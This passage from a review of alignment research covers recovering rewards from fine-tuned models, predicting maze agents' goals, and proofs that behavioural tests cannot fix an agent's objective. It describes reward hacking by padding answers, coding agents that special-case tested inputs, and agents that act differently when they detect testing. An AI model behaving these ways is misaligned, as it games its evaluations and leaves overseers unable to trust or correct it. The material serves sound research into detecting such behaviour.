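| Bou and colleagues | up to 8 billion | 73% of pairs ranked correctly for helpfulness | similar reduction in toxicity, except after the first round |
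| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion | 84–88% of pairs ranked correctly | preferred to the original in 46–49% of comparisons |

In the last row, 50% would mean that the judge, another language model, had no preference between the two.

The first result is weaker than it looks. Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic outputs with toxic ones, so they had already selected for the property they hoped to find. Fine-tuning barely changed the larger model, reducing its rate of toxic outputs only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the one recovered from the smaller model. This suggests that much of the accuracy came from the labels rather than the model's behaviour. When the original fine-tuning had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance.

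Beigi and colleagues recovered the reward without having to label the answers as good or bad, which makes their test more convincing. They don't claim to recover the exact training reward. They also split the recovered reward into features and looked for those that drive reward hacking, such as padding an answer to make it longer. This step required 100 to 500 known examples of the hacking in question, so it may miss kinds nobody has anticipated.

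The non-identifiability caused practical problems too. Joselowitz and colleagues obtained 60 rewards from one training run. Several had similar accuracy but gave very different scores, some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on their first-round reward estimate, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly. Estimates from later rounds did not have this effect. Bou and colleagues' distribution over reward weights had narrowed by then, but it covered only linear rewards, which they acknowledge are restrictive for complex behaviour.

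Bou and colleagues also found that the uncertainty in their reward rises with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. High uncertainty can therefore warn that an estimate is unreliable. For a linear reward, though, this correlation follows almost automatically from the variance formula, so it is little evidence that estimates closer to the data are right.

### Predicting which goal a network will pursue

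Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest one way to predict a network's goal from its training history. Their agents trained on one kind of coloured shape or on two in sequence, then chose between pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes absent from training. Crosses had the strongest influence on what agents later pursued, and the colour black had the weakest.

To predict these choices, Brown and Young give each feature a value and add up the values of an object's features. Training on an object raises its total value to a fixed level. The increase goes mostly to the features that the network picks up most easily, which they call salient. For example, suppose training raises the total to 5 and shape gets four times as much of any increase as colour:

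| Training so far | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Black crosses only | 4 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 4, so the second stage adds only 1. Black gets 0.2 of that, and red keeps the value it had. The agent's most recent training rewarded only black crosses, but the model predicts that the agent will choose a red ring over a black one 69% of the time. In the experiments, value learned in the first stage also persisted, and a feature shared between the stages left less value for new features.

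The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young used the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in an extended data set, although each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on.

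This is a fitted model, not a theorem. It comes from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single run for each training sequence. The preference for shapes may be limited to networks that process images.

### Why passing the same tests leaves the goal open

Developers usually judge a finished model by testing it, and many tests reduce its behaviour to a score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, point out that two agents can get the same score in different ways. For example, one coding agent might fix a bug, while another writes special cases for the inputs that the tests check. Both would pass, but someone reading their code would see the difference.

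Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that even a complete record of the tests may not be enough. The theorem allows an agent to respond to a signal that tends to accompany testing, such as the style of the prompts. It assumes that

- the tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions;
- the possible agents include some that respond to the signal;
- two agents with different objectives behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently in some others.

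No test of this kind can then tell the two agents apart. The probability of any record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's responses. These probabilities are the same for both agents, so every possible record is equally likely under either objective, no matter how many times the tests are repeated.

The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which can hold even if the agent can't recognise a test. For example, the training reward and the version that adds 10 for staying in Hall satisfy it if every test starts in Left or Right. A signal that tells the agent it is being tested makes the problem worse. Adding more prompts to the test may not help, because the agent may answer the same prompt differently when the signal is absent. Like the argument about indifference by Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows that a bad objective is possible, not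 that it is likely.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how much behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions between the two, and let I be the mutual information between the setting and what the agent observes, measured with natural logarithms. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, then

```
V ≤ √( 2·I )
```

Suppose an agent has to cross a field of lava, and guardrails mark the safe path in every test but in only half of real cases. If tests and real cases otherwise look the same, I is 0.22 and V is at most 0.66. An agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing would have a V of 0.5. If the guardrails were present in 98% of real cases, the upper limit on V would fall to 0.12.

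To make the limit small, developers therefore have to make tests look like real use in every way the agent can observe, including the prompts. Even if I is zero, the limit applies to overall frequencies, and a test with 10,000 prompts would still have a 99% chance of missing a prompt that occurs once in a million.
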